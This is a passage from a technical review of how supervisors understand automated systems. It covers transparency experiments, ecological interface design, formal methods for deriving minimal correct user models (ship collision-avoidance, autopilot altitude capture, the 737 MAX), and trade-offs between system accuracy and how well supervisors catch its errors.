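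Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine-learning program. There was no evidence that the students benefited from seeing which measurements had influenced the program, the rules it had followed, or both. But an experiment this small can easily miss a real effect. The Western Australian group calculated that it needed 73 participants for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.43. With 24 participants, the chance would be only about 50%.

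All three syntheses may overstate the benefits of transparency if researchers tend not to publish experiments that found no benefit. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed this risk or the quality of the studies. The present evidence suggests that transparency usually helps people make better use of good advice when their job is to accept or reject proposals. The evidence that it helps them catch bad advice is much weaker.

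### Can students stand in for supervisors?

Twelve of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used people without expertise in the job, typically students or members of the public. Only four used experts, and in two of those the experts were ordinary car drivers. Licensed reactor crews and pilots are scarce, so students are easier to recruit in the numbers a reliable experiment needs. The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants.

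Expertise could increase or reduce the benefit of transparency. Professionals may gain little from seeing the reasons for a proposal if they can already tell from experience that it is wrong, but they may also be the only people who know enough to find a flaw in those reasons. The students in Western Australia had about 20 practice missions and were still improving when the experiments ended, so the displays may have helped them partly because they had barely learned the task.

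The task also differs from most supervision. Participants had to make a decision in every mission, so they never had to notice trouble after uneventful hours. The Recommender was usually wrong about once in four or five missions, and participants learned of each mistake within seconds. A navigator may go months without seeing the collision-avoidance software make a serious mistake, and may never find out about a minor one. Since people caught fewer errors when the Recommender was wrong less often, these experiments probably overestimate how many errors that navigator would catch.

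## How complexity limits what a supervisor can understand

The Recommender in the Western Australian experiments compared two vehicles on three scores, so its whole calculation fitted on one screen. Few systems that need a supervisor are that small. As a system grows, the supervisor must learn more beforehand and take in more when a decision is due, until a complete description of the system is no use to anyone who has to act on it.

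### Where the difficulty comes from

The number of possible combinations of modes and rules grows quickly. Suppose a ship's collision-avoidance software has ten on-off settings, such as whether it may change speed and whether it uses the cameras. If every combination is possible, the software has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. With twenty settings, it has 1,048,576. A navigator who studied one state a minute without stopping would need about 17 hours for the smaller system and about two years for the larger one.

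A system with many states can still be easy to understand if each setting has the same effect whatever the others are, because the navigator then has only ten effects to learn. If any two settings can change each other's effects, the navigator must also learn 45 pairs. If any group of two or more settings can have its own effect, there are 1,013 groups to learn. The crew at Bangalore faced an interaction of this kind, because selecting a lower altitude had one effect inside a 200-foot band and another outside it.

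Separate devices can interact too. Amelink (2010) points out in *Ecological Automation Design* that automation adds connections between the parts of a system, and opens with the crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 near Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. The left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, failed during the approach. The automatic throttle relied on it and cut the engines' power as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The Dutch Safety Board found that the crew had no information about this connection, and that the only indication of the throttle's mode was the word "RETARD" on the flight displays. Without that information, a pilot could understand each device and still not see what was happening.

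The surroundings can be complicated even when the system is not. Scali and Macredie, in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, identify time pressure, unpredictability and the number of things to keep track of as sources of this complexity. Four ships form six pairs that might collide, while twelve form 66. Unpredictability is a particular problem when the system can foresee something the supervisor cannot, because a correct action may then look like a mistake.

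Hard situations also tend to make the system itself less reliable. Pharmer and colleagues built this tendency into an automated system that advised 56 psychology students on avoiding ship collisions. Its turn recommendations were never wrong on easy problems, but were wrong on 27% of moderate ones and 41% of hard ones. The students relied on it less as problems got harder, following 81% of its recommendations on easy problems, 73% on moderate ones and 64% on hard ones. Pharmer and colleagues had expected the opposite. The half of the students who also saw how confident the system was followed 61% of its wrong advice, compared with 51% for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

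A supervisor's knowledge can also go out of date. Suppose an update stops the collision-avoidance software from missing small wooden boats but makes it slower to recognise ferries. The display looks the same, so the navigator keeps watching for the old mistake. A system that learns while in service can change like this without anyone announcing an update. Even a system that stopped learning before installation may contain no rules that a manual could list. Skraaning and colleagues raise the possibility that nuclear plants will acquire automation that neither its designers nor its operators can understand.

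Finally, a crowded display can make a simple system hard to follow. In one experiment reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, people looked at the display for longer as the researchers added symbols. In another, more text increased the workload people reported.

Designers can remove only some of this difficulty. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) start from control theory's law of requisite variety, which holds that a complex system needs a complex controller. They conclude that the complexity of a process does not go away, so the designer, the machine or the operator has to deal with it. For example, a designer can tidy a cluttered radar screen without losing information, but this does not reduce the number of ships in a busy strait.

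### The navigator experiment

Showing people more of a system's reasoning might help them cope with a complicated situation, or it might add to what they have to process. In 2024, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested this in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*. They asked 34 navigators to interpret what a collision-avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations. At four levels of transparency, the system showed different amounts of its decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

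The situations had two levels of complexity, which Van de Merwe and colleagues defined by how freely the supervised ship could manoeuvre. At low complexity, the ship could turn in any direction to avoid a collision, while at high complexity an obstacle such as a buoy or another ship ruled out some turns.

| Measure | More transparency | More complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse |
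| Mental workload | No increase | Higher |
| Time to understand the system's decision and plan | Longer when the display showed its reasoning | Longer |

For the most part, complexity did harm regardless of what the display showed. The exception was understanding, the second of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Transparency cancelled the effect of complexity on understanding, and navigators understood the system's reasoning better even in difficult traffic. This is probably because, when a turn is blocked, the system's choice looks odd until the display shows what is blocking it.

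The extra understanding took time, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in applying the result where time is critical. Supervisors may need that understanding most in those situations. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, find that unsafe human control actions on autonomous ships are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

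The experiment is good evidence about professionals, which is rare in this field, but it covers only one source of difficulty. The traffic became more complicated but the software did not, and the increase was modest because the ship could be in direct conflict with only one other vessel at a time. The navigators were also asked to interpret the system, so the results show how well they understood it but not how many of its mistakes they would have caught.

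### What designers can do, and what it costs

The most reliable way to make a system easier to understand is to have it do less. Removing one of ten on-off settings halves the number of possible states, from 1,024 to 512. But someone may still have to do the work that a removed function did. If the software can no longer change the ship's speed, the navigator has to change it by hand when an encounter requires it, and those encounters may well be the difficult ones. Removing a function causes the least trouble when hardly anyone uses it.

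A designer can instead keep the functions and make the system's behaviour more regular. Pharmer and colleagues did this in an earlier experiment with 72 students. Their adviser's calculation took account of the collision regulations, which favour turning right and passing behind the other ship, and they told the students this. The students followed 72% of its correct turn advice, compared with 66% in a previous study whose adviser ignored the regulations. They followed 68% of its wrong advice, compared with 85%. Both changes are in the right direction, but they are not strong evidence that more regular behaviour helps, because the two studies used different people, the calculation and the instructions changed together, and each student saw only four wrong recommendations.

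Regular behaviour can reduce performance. In some of these encounters a left turn was safer, so an adviser that always recommended a right turn would have been predictable but sometimes wrong. How much accuracy to give up for a simpler system is a separate question.

A system can be described more abstractly without changing how it behaves. In an example from Scali and Macredie, a software navigator directs a human driver to a series of places. When there are few places, it shows the exact position of each and the planned order of visits. When new places arrive too fast for the driver to follow, it instead shows how densely they are clustered in each part of the map, plus the exact position of the next one. The driver must have practised with both descriptions, and the software has to make the switch obvious, or the driver may misread the map.

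Density maps simplify what the driver sees, but they lose detail. A driver who sees only densities cannot notice that the software has put one place on the wrong side of a river. Scali and Macredie acknowledge this trade-off and had not yet tested their proposal when they wrote. Exact methods can find simplifications that lose nothing the supervisor needs, but a density map is not one of those simplifications.

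People may need both top-down and bottom-up explanations of an automated system. Berning's master's thesis, *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, compared the two. Top-down explanations were better for answering questions about the automation's strategy, while bottom-up ones were more useful for predicting its reasons for particular decisions. The study had only ten participants, who saw only static situations.

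Many designers would therefore show a summary and reveal the detail on request. This keeps the screen clear, but the supervisor has to know when to ask. People in the Western Australian experiments asked for the detail on fewer than half of their missions. If the summary looks normal while the system is going wrong, the supervisor has no reason to ask, so the summary has to include whatever would arouse suspicion.

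The remaining option is to hide the automation entirely. This causes the supervisor no problems until the automation fails in a way it cannot handle. Then, as with MCAS, the supervisor must deal with the system's full complexity for the first time during an emergency.

### Ecological interface design

A display that leaves things out can work well in every situation its designer foresaw, but Vicente and Rasmussen were concerned with the situations the designer did not foresee. They divide events into familiar ones, which operators handle by habit; unfamiliar ones that designers foresaw and prepared for; and unfamiliar ones that nobody foresaw. Their approach grew out of research at Risø, a Danish national laboratory. Researchers there had reviewed 29 serious cases in the nuclear industry and 100 air accidents, and found that the errors that caused accidents arose in situations that designers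 had not anticipated or could not have.

Control room designers had usually listed faults and worked out what information an operator would need to diagnose each one. This method cannot prepare operators for a fault that is not on the list. Vicente and Rasmussen proposed displaying the constraints of the work instead, meaning the relationships that hold as long as everything is working. They called this ecological interface design because it starts from the fit between people and their working environment.

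A water tank shows the idea. As long as the tank is sound:

rate of change of volume = inflow − outflow

If 10 litres of water a second flow into a tank and 8 flow out, the volume should rise by 2 litres a second. If it stays the same, water is escaping or a sensor is wrong. An operator can notice this even if nobody anticipated a leak, but only if the display shows inflow, outflow and volume. If it shows only the volume, a steady reading looks normal.

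Nobody can tell in advance which relationship will break, so the display has to cover all those that matter to the system's goals. That could be overwhelming. Vicente and Rasmussen organise the information in what they call an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same plant at several levels. For a plant that supplies hot water, it might look like this:

| Level | What it describes | Example |
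|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Enough water at the right temperature |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass and energy | Water in against water out, heat in against heat out |
| Generalised function | Basic processes | Pumping, storing, heating |
| Physical function | Components and their connections | Pump A at 60%, valve B open |
| Physical form | Appearance and location | Pump A is next to the north wall |

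An operator can move up a level to see why a function matters, or down a level to see how the plant performs it. An operator who finds the water too cold, for example, can look at the heat balance, see that too little heat is going in, and then check only the heater and whatever supplies it. This keeps all of the system's detail available without making the operator look at it all at once.

The relationships should also be visible at a glance, because people tend to rely on what they see rather than what they know. Vicente and Rasmussen cite experiments in which Baruch Fischhoff and others showed people diagrams of possible faults with some categories missing. Both technical experts and novices largely overlooked the missing categories. In a study of management decisions, people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram, so a simplified display that looks complete can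 do harm.

The operators at Three Mile Island judged how much water was in the reactor's cooling system from the level in one connected tank, the pressuriser. This simple cue normally worked, but it stopped working once water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the operators did not know about this limit. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the display should have shown directly that the coolant had reached boiling conditions. The operators would then not have needed to remember when the cue was valid.

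One experiment tested part of the approach with a simulated plant that had two reservoirs. One display showed the component settings and the variables the operator had to control. The other added the higher levels of the hierarchy. People watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds and then said what, if anything, was wrong. They had no training in diagnosing faults and did not know which faults to expect. They diagnosed faults better with the fuller display, but mainly if they already knew the theory behind the plant. An ecological display seems to help people use their knowledge of how things work more than it replaces that knowledge.

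*Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes how designers have since extended the approach to cars, aircraft and air traffic control. In *Ecological Interface Design* (2016), a conference paper on air traffic control, a feature added to an ecological display helped people detect sensor failures, especially in complex traffic.

Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that the approach has limits. Designers can display only the constraints they know about, some quantities cannot be measured, and noisy sensors make a plant that is working normally look slightly wrong all the time. The tank equation also cannot show supervisors which mode the automatic controller is in or what it will do next, although it can show that water is going missing.

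Amelink tried to close this gap by having the person and the automation work from the same constraints. An aircraft's energy, for example, is the sum of a part due to height and a part due to speed:

E = mgh + ½mv²

Here m is the aircraft's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, h the height and v the speed. The engines add energy, while raising or lowering the nose mostly converts speed into height or height into speed. A pilot who is too low and too fast may have the right total energy and need only raise the nose, but one who is too low and too slow needs more power. Amelink designed a display that shows this energy balance, and a preliminary evaluation suggested that it helped pilots to fly approaches. Amelink also analysed an existing autopilot that works on the same principle. A pilot with both the display and this autopilot could judge the autopilot's throttle commands against the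 energy shown, without knowing the details of its program.

### Full, attainable and minimal comprehension

For some automation, no display will give operators a complete understanding. Skraaning and colleagues therefore distinguish three levels of understanding that designers of future nuclear plants could aim for.

Full comprehension means that operators deeply understand how the automation works inside. This is the right target when operators must improvise after a failure and the automation is small or regular enough to learn, such as a controller for a single valve. This view fits Skraaning and Jamieson's finding that transparent displays helped crews with automation of individual components, but not with an agent that ran a whole start-up. Full comprehension is an unrealistic target for all the automation in a plant because nobody can study a million states.

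Attainable comprehension means that operators can form a simplified rationale for the decisions of otherwise opaque automation. Skraaning and colleagues compare such automation to a translucent box, and had found no established method for designing one. They say the rationale is meant to justify the automation's decisions and build trust in them. That is a poor aim for supervision, since a persuasive rationale can lead operators to accept wrong decisions as well as right ones. Attainable comprehension is still a defensible target if the rationale would look different when the automation is wrong, and if operators have the time and evidence to check it. For example, if a program reports a leaking pipe and cites falling pressure and rising humidity in a particular room, an operator can check both. The operator has nothing to check if the program reports only that the data match a leak with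 92% confidence.

Minimal comprehension means that operators don't notice the automation at all. This is defensible if the automation, like a car's stability control, detects its own faults and leaves the operator with a system that still works when it fails. Skraaning and colleagues hold that a plant's owners and its regulator must be able to find out how and why automation failed, so that the failure doesn't happen again. Operators can do without that knowledge only if engineers and investigators have it, and perhaps nobody has it for a system that learned its behaviour from data.

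More capable automation has so far tended to be harder to understand, and Skraaning and colleagues worry that a nuclear industry that rejects all opaque systems will fall behind its competitors. They suggest that plants might begin with opaque programs that only advise operators. A person would then review each recommendation before it could affect the reactor, but how much this protects the plant depends on whether that person can tell when a recommendation is wrong.

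## Finding the simplest description that is still correct

When engineers can list everything a system does, they can work out exactly how much of it a supervisor needs to know. Asaf Degani, a human factors researcher at NASA, and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, developed a method for this around 2000. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, they observe that designers were choosing what to leave out by intuition, and offer their method instead. It specifies which facts the display and manual must convey, but not colours, symbols or layout.

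### The machine, the task and the user model

The procedure starts from a machine model, which lists every state the system can be in and every transition between states. An event triggers each transition. Some events are the supervisor's commands and others happen automatically, but the same event in the same state must always have the same result.

For example, a ship's collision-avoidance program might have six states. A switch sets it to "ask" or "tell". On "ask", the ship turns only if the navigator approves. On "tell", it also turns by itself 30 seconds after the collision alarm. A tone sounds at that point on both settings, but on "ask" it is only a reminder. Either of two identical computers can steer the ship through the turn.

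| State | Ship | Events, and the state each leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Ask", no alarm | Holding course | Switch → 2; alarm → 3 |
| 2. "Tell", no alarm | Holding course | Switch → 1; alarm → 4 |
| 3. "Ask", after an alarm | Holding course | Approve → 5; tone → 3 |
| 4. "Tell", after an alarm | Holding course | Approve → 5; tone → 5 |
| 5. Main computer steering | Turning | Changeover → 6; end of turn → 1 |
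| 6. Backup computer steering | Turning | Changeover → 5; end of turn → 1 |

If a row doesn't list the switch or the Approve button, using it in that state does nothing.

The task determines which states the supervisor must tell apart. Here the navigator must know whether the ship is holding its course or turning, and which of the two it will do after the next event. States 1 to 4 therefore form one class, and states 5 and 6 form another.

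The user model is the simplified version of the machine that the display and manual describe. It is what a perfectly attentive reader would believe, so a real navigator may know less. Suppose the manual says only that the ship holds its course until the navigator presses Approve, and that the tone is a reminder. The user model then has two states, Holding and Turning.

### Running both models together

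To check a user model, an engineer starts it alongside the machine model and follows every sequence of events that the machine allows. After each event, the machine moves to its next state and the user model moves to the state that the manual predicts. Three kinds of mismatch can result.

| Faulty state | What is wrong | Example with the two-state manual |
|---|---|---|
| Error state | The machine is in one mode and the user model is in another | On "tell", the tone sounds and the ship turns, but the user model still has it holding course |
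| Blocking state | The machine can make an observable change that the user model leaves out | The same manual without the sentence about the tone, which then sounds |
| Augmenting state | The user model includes a change that the machine will not make | The navigator presses Approve before any alarm and expects a turn |

The names vary between papers. Heymann and Degani name only error and blocking states in their report. Ukawa, Ushio and colleagues call an augmenting state a "refusal state" when the machine does not respond to a user's command. This difference matters in practice because the check follows the machine's transitions, so it misses a button that does nothing, unless the machine model records the press as a transition from a state back to itself. With that transition included, the third example shows up as an error state.

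The user model can leave out some events without causing any of these faults. A designer can hide an event, or give several events the same label, as long as the navigator can still follow the modes that matter.

### The reduction algorithm

A designer who writes and checks one manual after another might never find a correct one, or might settle for one that is longer than necessary. Heymann and Degani therefore adapted a 1950s method for simplifying switching circuits. Their version identifies which states the supervisor never needs to tell apart.

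Two states are compatible if they belong to the same class and every sequence of events that is possible from both leads to the same class. There may be endlessly many sequences, so the algorithm works backwards from the differences that matter. States p and q must stay distinct if either of these holds:

- p and q belong to different classes
- some event takes p to p′ and q to q′, and p′ and q′ must stay distinct

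The ship's six states form 15 pairs, and the algorithm goes through them like this:

1. Mark every pair that combines a holding state with a turning state. There are eight.
2. Mark every other pair that a single event takes to a marked pair. The tone takes states 3 and 4 to 3 and 5, so (3,4) gets a mark. Approve does nothing in states 1 and 2 but starts a turn from 3 and 4, so (1,3), (1,4), (2,3) and (2,4) get marks too.
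3. Repeat until nothing changes. The alarm takes states 1 and 2 to 3 and 4, which now have a mark, so (1,2) gets one. The next round adds none.
4. Form the largest possible groups that contain no marked pair. These are {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} and {5,6}.
5. Choose enough groups to include every state, and leave out any that are superfluous. Here all five are necessary.

Merging states 5 and 6 is safe because the ship does the same thing whichever computer is steering. Switching computers now leads from the merged state back to itself, so the display can leave the switch out.

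Merging states 1 and 2 would cause mode confusion. The ship holds its course in both, even just after an alarm. But 30 seconds later, a navigator who expected the ship to wait for approval would find it turning. The algorithm found this difference only in its second round of marking, and a designer who looks just one event ahead could easily miss it.

The result also depends on how the engineer writes the machine model. If it leaves out button presses that do nothing, states 1 and 3 no longer share any events. The algorithm compares only events that both states have, so these two can merge. Two different three-state user models are then possible. One groups the holding states by setting, as {1,3} and {2,4}. The other groups them as {1,4} and {2,3}, which would make a manual confusing, although it passes the same check for error and blocking states. Heymann and Degani acknowledge that there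 can be several minimal models and that they need not be intuitive, and they leave the choice to the designer. Both three-state models also have an augmenting state, because they allow Approve to start a turn before any alarm.

The paper's main example is a car transmission with eight internal states in three gears. Pushing the lever up from Low gives Medium in the first two Low states and High in the third, so a driver whose manual lists only the three gears cannot predict the result. Splitting Low into two states fails after a single automatic shift, because the user model then predicts High while the machine still goes to Medium. The algorithm keeps all three Low states and merges the other five into two, which leaves five states in total.

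A driver using this five-state model has to count the automatic shifts. If a light came on only in the third Low state, the driver wouldn't have to count, and two Low states would be enough. The algorithm can find that solution only if the engineer treats the shift into the third state as a separate event, so a designer still has to think about what the display could show before running the algorithm.

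### An autopilot that ignores the selected altitude

Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, applied the check to an airliner's autopilot. They worked out its machine model from extensive simulator flights. The task was to know at every moment whether the aircraft would eventually level off at the altitude the pilot had selected.

As the aircraft approaches that altitude, the autopilot switches to "capture" mode and begins to level off. A problem arises if the pilot selects a new altitude during the capture. Suppose an aircraft climbing to 27,000 feet entered capture mode at 26,000 and is now at 26,500.

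| New altitude selected | What the training manual predicts | What the autopilot does |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 feet | Levels off at 28,000 | Levels off at 28,000 |
| 26,200 feet | Keeps climbing with no limit | Levels off at 26,200 |
| 24,000 feet | Keeps climbing with no limit | Keeps climbing with no limit |

According to the manual, the autopilot compares the new altitude with the aircraft's current altitude. In fact, it compares the new altitude with the altitude at which capture mode began, which no display shows. When Degani and colleagues ran the machine model and the manual's user model together, the event "pilot changes the altitude" led from capture mode to two different results, and the pilot could not tell which to expect. The user model reduces the machine's twelve kinds of event to seven, so it gives the same label to events that the pilot needs to distinguish. The check also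 found a similar ambiguity when the pilot moves the vertical speed wheel while the aircraft is holding its altitude.

The paper supports the analysis with a pilot's incident report. A crew climbing to 27,000 feet was passing 26,500 when it was told to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected 24,000 while the autopilot was in capture mode, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was by then 28,500 feet.

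This incident is weaker evidence for the hidden altitude than it seems. Since 24,000 feet was below both altitudes, the manual's rule would have predicted the climb correctly. The crew more likely missed the change of mode. The display showed "Vertical Speed" whether or not the aircraft was going to level off. To tell which, pilots had to compare the current altitude with the selected one, and many did not know they had to.

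One remedy would be to indicate plainly that the aircraft will not level off, which would help in both situations. Another would be to make the autopilot follow the manual's rule. Pilots could then predict its behaviour from the current altitude, which they can already see, but they would still have to remember to compare the two.

### Combéfis and Pecheur's stricter test

Sébastien Combéfis and Charles Pecheur, computer scientists at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, built on this work with a requirement they call full control. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2011), in *Learning System Abstractions for Human Operators*, define it by two conditions that must hold after every possible sequence of events:

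commands that work in the machine = commands in the user model

observations the machine can produce ⊆ observations in the user model

The user model must therefore contain exactly the commands that work at each moment, and every observation that might occur then. This rules out the three-state models of the ship, because they include the Approve command before an alarm, when it does nothing.

Before writing a manual, designers can check whether the same observable history can leave the machine in two states in which different commands work. If it can, no user model can give full control, and the designer has to change the machine or display more of its behaviour. In *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, Combéfis (2013) calls machines without this ambiguity full-control deterministic.

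The second condition allows the user model to include observations that never occur. This is reasonable for someone who only needs to avoid surprises, but less so for a supervisor, who may draw conclusions from the absence of an alert. The manual for Lion Air's pilots described a sensor disagreement alert that did not work on their aircraft, but this would not have violated either condition. The method can catch such a fault, but only if engineers treat sensor disagreement as a mode the pilots must recognise.

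Combéfis and colleagues tested an algorithm that builds the user model step by step. It tries out sequences of events on the machine model, proposes a user model and corrects it whenever a sequence violates full control. Some of their results were:

| Machine | States and transitions in the machine | States and transitions in the user model |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle transmission | 8 and 20 | 5 and 14 |
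| Air conditioner | 154 and 885 | 27 and 150 |
| Alarm clock | 1,734 and 67,535 | 5 and 15 |
| Video recorder | 3,352 and 15,082 | 2 and 9 |

The alarm clock took longest, at about 31 seconds. An earlier algorithm could not handle it because some of the clock's states fit into more than one group.

The video recorder's result is very small but nearly useless. Full control requires only two states, because every command works once the recorder is on. Someone who wants to know whether the machine is recording needs a model with more states. Engineers can add modes such as recording to the system model and require the user model to track them, but they first have to decide which modes matter.

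For a larger test, Combéfis used an autopilot model from ADEPT, a NASA toolset for the early stages of interface design, and reports that the method found both known automation surprises and new ones. *Automatic Detection of Potential Automation Surprises for ADEPT Models* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2016) describes how to detect potential surprises automatically within that toolset. Designers could then correct them while changes are still easy to make.

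### The column switch on the 737 MAX

Degani also worked with Barshi and colleagues on the formal analysis of the Boeing 737 MAX. They modelled a small part of the system that moves the horizontal stabiliser. This part includes the switch that stops the stabiliser's motor when a pilot pulls back on the control column, unless MCAS is active.

In the reduction algorithm, "autopilot pushing the nose down" and "MCAS pushing the nose down" are two states of the machine. If the task is to know whether the stabiliser will stop moving, the algorithm marks this pair in its first round, because pulling back on the column stops the motor in the autopilot state but not in the MCAS state. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS had a user model that merged the two states.

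Barshi and colleagues suggest that designers could address this gap with a prominent mode indication, an alert or training. Training alone would not have been enough, because the pilot also has to know which system is moving the stabiliser at that moment.

They did the analysis after the accidents, when they knew where to look, so it does not prove that designers would have found the problem in time. Designers quite plausibly could have, because the conflict follows from the logic of the switch alone, and seeing it did not require foreseeing a broken sensor. But the model would not have shown that one bad sensor could set off MCAS repeatedly unless somebody had included that failure. Nor could it show whether a frightened crew, with the column shaking and several warnings active, could use the information.

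### What the method requires

Engineers first need a complete and accurate model of the machine. The algorithm would have to consider about 550 billion pairs of states for a system with twenty independent on-off settings. Combéfis and colleagues say that scaling up is a major direction for further work, since autopilots and similar systems would challenge any formal technique. Engineers can model one part of a system at a time, but then they must be sure that the other parts do not affect it. Speed, altitude and elapsed time are also hard to model because they vary continuously. The autopilot analysis avoided this problem by recording only whether a new altitude was ahead of or behind a critical one.

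The reduction is correct only for the task the engineers chose. Hiding the changeover between the ship's two computers is safe if both work. If a fault makes them change over every few seconds, the navigator will see nothing unusual until both fail. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted displays to reveal unforeseen events like this. A designer should treat the smallest correct user model as the minimum to convey, and add whatever would help the supervisor notice that the machine no longer matches that model.

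The method also assumes that the supervisor knows the user model perfectly and notices every event in it. Barshi and colleagues point out that a person's model decays with time and lack of practice, and that fatigue and stress degrade it further. A navigator who comes on watch after somebody else has moved the switch to "tell" has missed an event, and will misread the ship's behaviour even with a perfect memory of the manual. A display that always shows the current setting prevents this. Similarly, a pilot could note the altitude when capture mode begins, but it would be unwise to design an autopilot that relies on pilots doing so.

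Engineers cannot apply the method directly to a large neural network. They have no usable list of its states, and the same input can produce different outputs if the system selects among them at random. They also cannot mark in advance a class of internal states that means "the answer is correct." But they can apply the method to the conventional software around a network. For example, if a setting determines whether an AI agent needs approval before it deletes a file, engineers can list the approval system's states and transitions and check what its users are told, as they can for "ask" and "tell" on the ship.

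## Choosing between a simpler system and a more accurate one

Heymann and Degani's method shortens the description of a machine without changing the machine. If even the shortest correct description is too long to learn, a designer can simplify the machine itself. When simplifying the machine makes it less accurate, as with collision-avoidance software that always turns to starboard, the simpler system is worth having only if the supervisor catches enough of its extra errors.

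### A formula for the team's accuracy

Suppose that every output is either right or wrong, and that an override replaces a wrong answer with the right one and a right answer with a wrong one. This is what happens when there are only two options. The accuracy of the supervisor and the system together is then:

team accuracy = a + (1 − a)c − af

Here a is the system's accuracy without a supervisor, c is the share of its errors that the supervisor catches, and f is the share of its correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly overrides. In the display experiments' terms, c is the correct rejection rate and f is one minus the hit rate.

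Compare a complex system, A, with a simpler one, B, whose errors are easier to spot:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the system alone (a) | 95% | 92% |
| Share of errors caught (c) | 10% | 60% |
| Team accuracy if the supervisor never overrides a correct output | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| Share of correct outputs overridden (f) | 0.5% | 2% |
| Team accuracy with these wrong overrides | 95.03% | 94.96% |

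Without wrong overrides, B's team is more accurate, at 96.8% (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.60) compared with 95.5% (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10) for A's team. Wrong overrides lower B's team's accuracy by 1.84 percentage points and A's team's by less than half a point, so A's team ends up slightly more accurate.

The two teams make different kinds of mistake, though. Out of 1,000 outputs, A's supervisor misses 45 errors and wrongly overrides about 5 correct outputs. B's supervisor misses 32 and wrongly overrides about 18. If an undetected error does even 10% more harm than a wrong override, B is the better choice. An undetected error often does much more harm, since a supervisor at least knows about an override and may be able to reverse it.

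Overriding improves on leaving the system alone only if (1 − a)c is greater than af, which means:

c / f > a / (1 − a)

For a system that is 92% accurate, the supervisor must be at least 11.5 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, or the overrides will reduce accuracy. The required ratio is 19 at 95% accuracy and 99 at 99%. System A's supervisor has a ratio of 20, which is hardly better than having no supervisor.

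The formula also gives the share of B's errors that its supervisor must catch for B's team to match A running alone. If the supervisor never wrongly overrides B, this share is the difference between the two error rates divided by B's error rate, or (8 − 5) / 8 = 37.5%. If B were wrong 30% of the time, the share would be 83%. The case for a simpler system is therefore strong only if the system is almost as accurate and its simplicity actually helps people catch errors.

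### Errors that people can learn to expect

A supervisor who cannot judge an output directly may still know in which cases the system tends to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested what makes such cases easy to learn. People recruited online inspected objects on a simulated assembly line, with advice from a program called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's verdict earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Participants could instead press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The right answers were random, so participants could not learn to judge the objects themselves, only which ones Marvin got wrong, such as small circles.

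People scored higher when Marvin's errors fitted one description, such as red squares, than when they fitted two, such as red squares and small circles. They scored lower when the objects had more visible features, probably because there were more possible patterns to consider. With the same number of features, people did better when the errors were more specific, even though those errors needed a longer description.

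The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. People still improved with practice when Marvin was wrong on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and on no others. When it was wrong on 85% of those objects and 15% of the rest, the share of people who made the best choice stayed close to half.

These experiments show that two systems with the same accuracy can produce different team results. Bansal and colleagues say that a very small loss of accuracy can often bring a larger gain in team performance, but they did not test this by comparing a simple system with a more accurate, complicated one. They had only 25 people in each condition and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless participants, an exclusion that may make the learning look better than it was.

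A complex system can have a simple error pattern. A large neural network might fail only at night, for example, while a two-line formula might fail in scattered cases with nothing visible in common. A designer who wants supervisors to catch more errors should therefore consider the pattern of errors before the size of the model.

Knowing the pattern can even help people prevent errors. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a simulated battle in which researchers planted faults in an AI. In one version, the AI stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood a fault like this could draw the enemy out of that area and keep using the AI. The paper also suggests, though this too is not a result, that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make the better teammate.

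### Updates that improve the system and hurt the team

An update that makes a system more accurate can also lead its supervisor to catch fewer of its errors. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose AI is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

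Suppose the old version makes 50 errors in 1,000 patients, all involving younger patients, and the doctor catches 40, leaving 10. The new version makes only 20 errors, but the doctor accepts them all, so twice as many get through.

The assembly-line experiment had a similar result. Marvin started at 80% accuracy, and halfway through 150 objects the researchers updated it to 85%. If the update only removed errors, for example by making Marvin fail on small blue squares instead of all blue squares, people's scores rose. If it introduced new errors, people scored lower than they would have with no update, because they had to relearn when Marvin was wrong. They saw the result after every object, so they could relearn fairly quickly. A doctor who waits a month to see whether a patient returns would need much longer.

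The researchers measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained programs on 200 cases and then on 5,000, using data about reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. Accuracy improved every time, but the scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Most real updates probably change less, since a program trained on 200 cases has a lot of room to improve.

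Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

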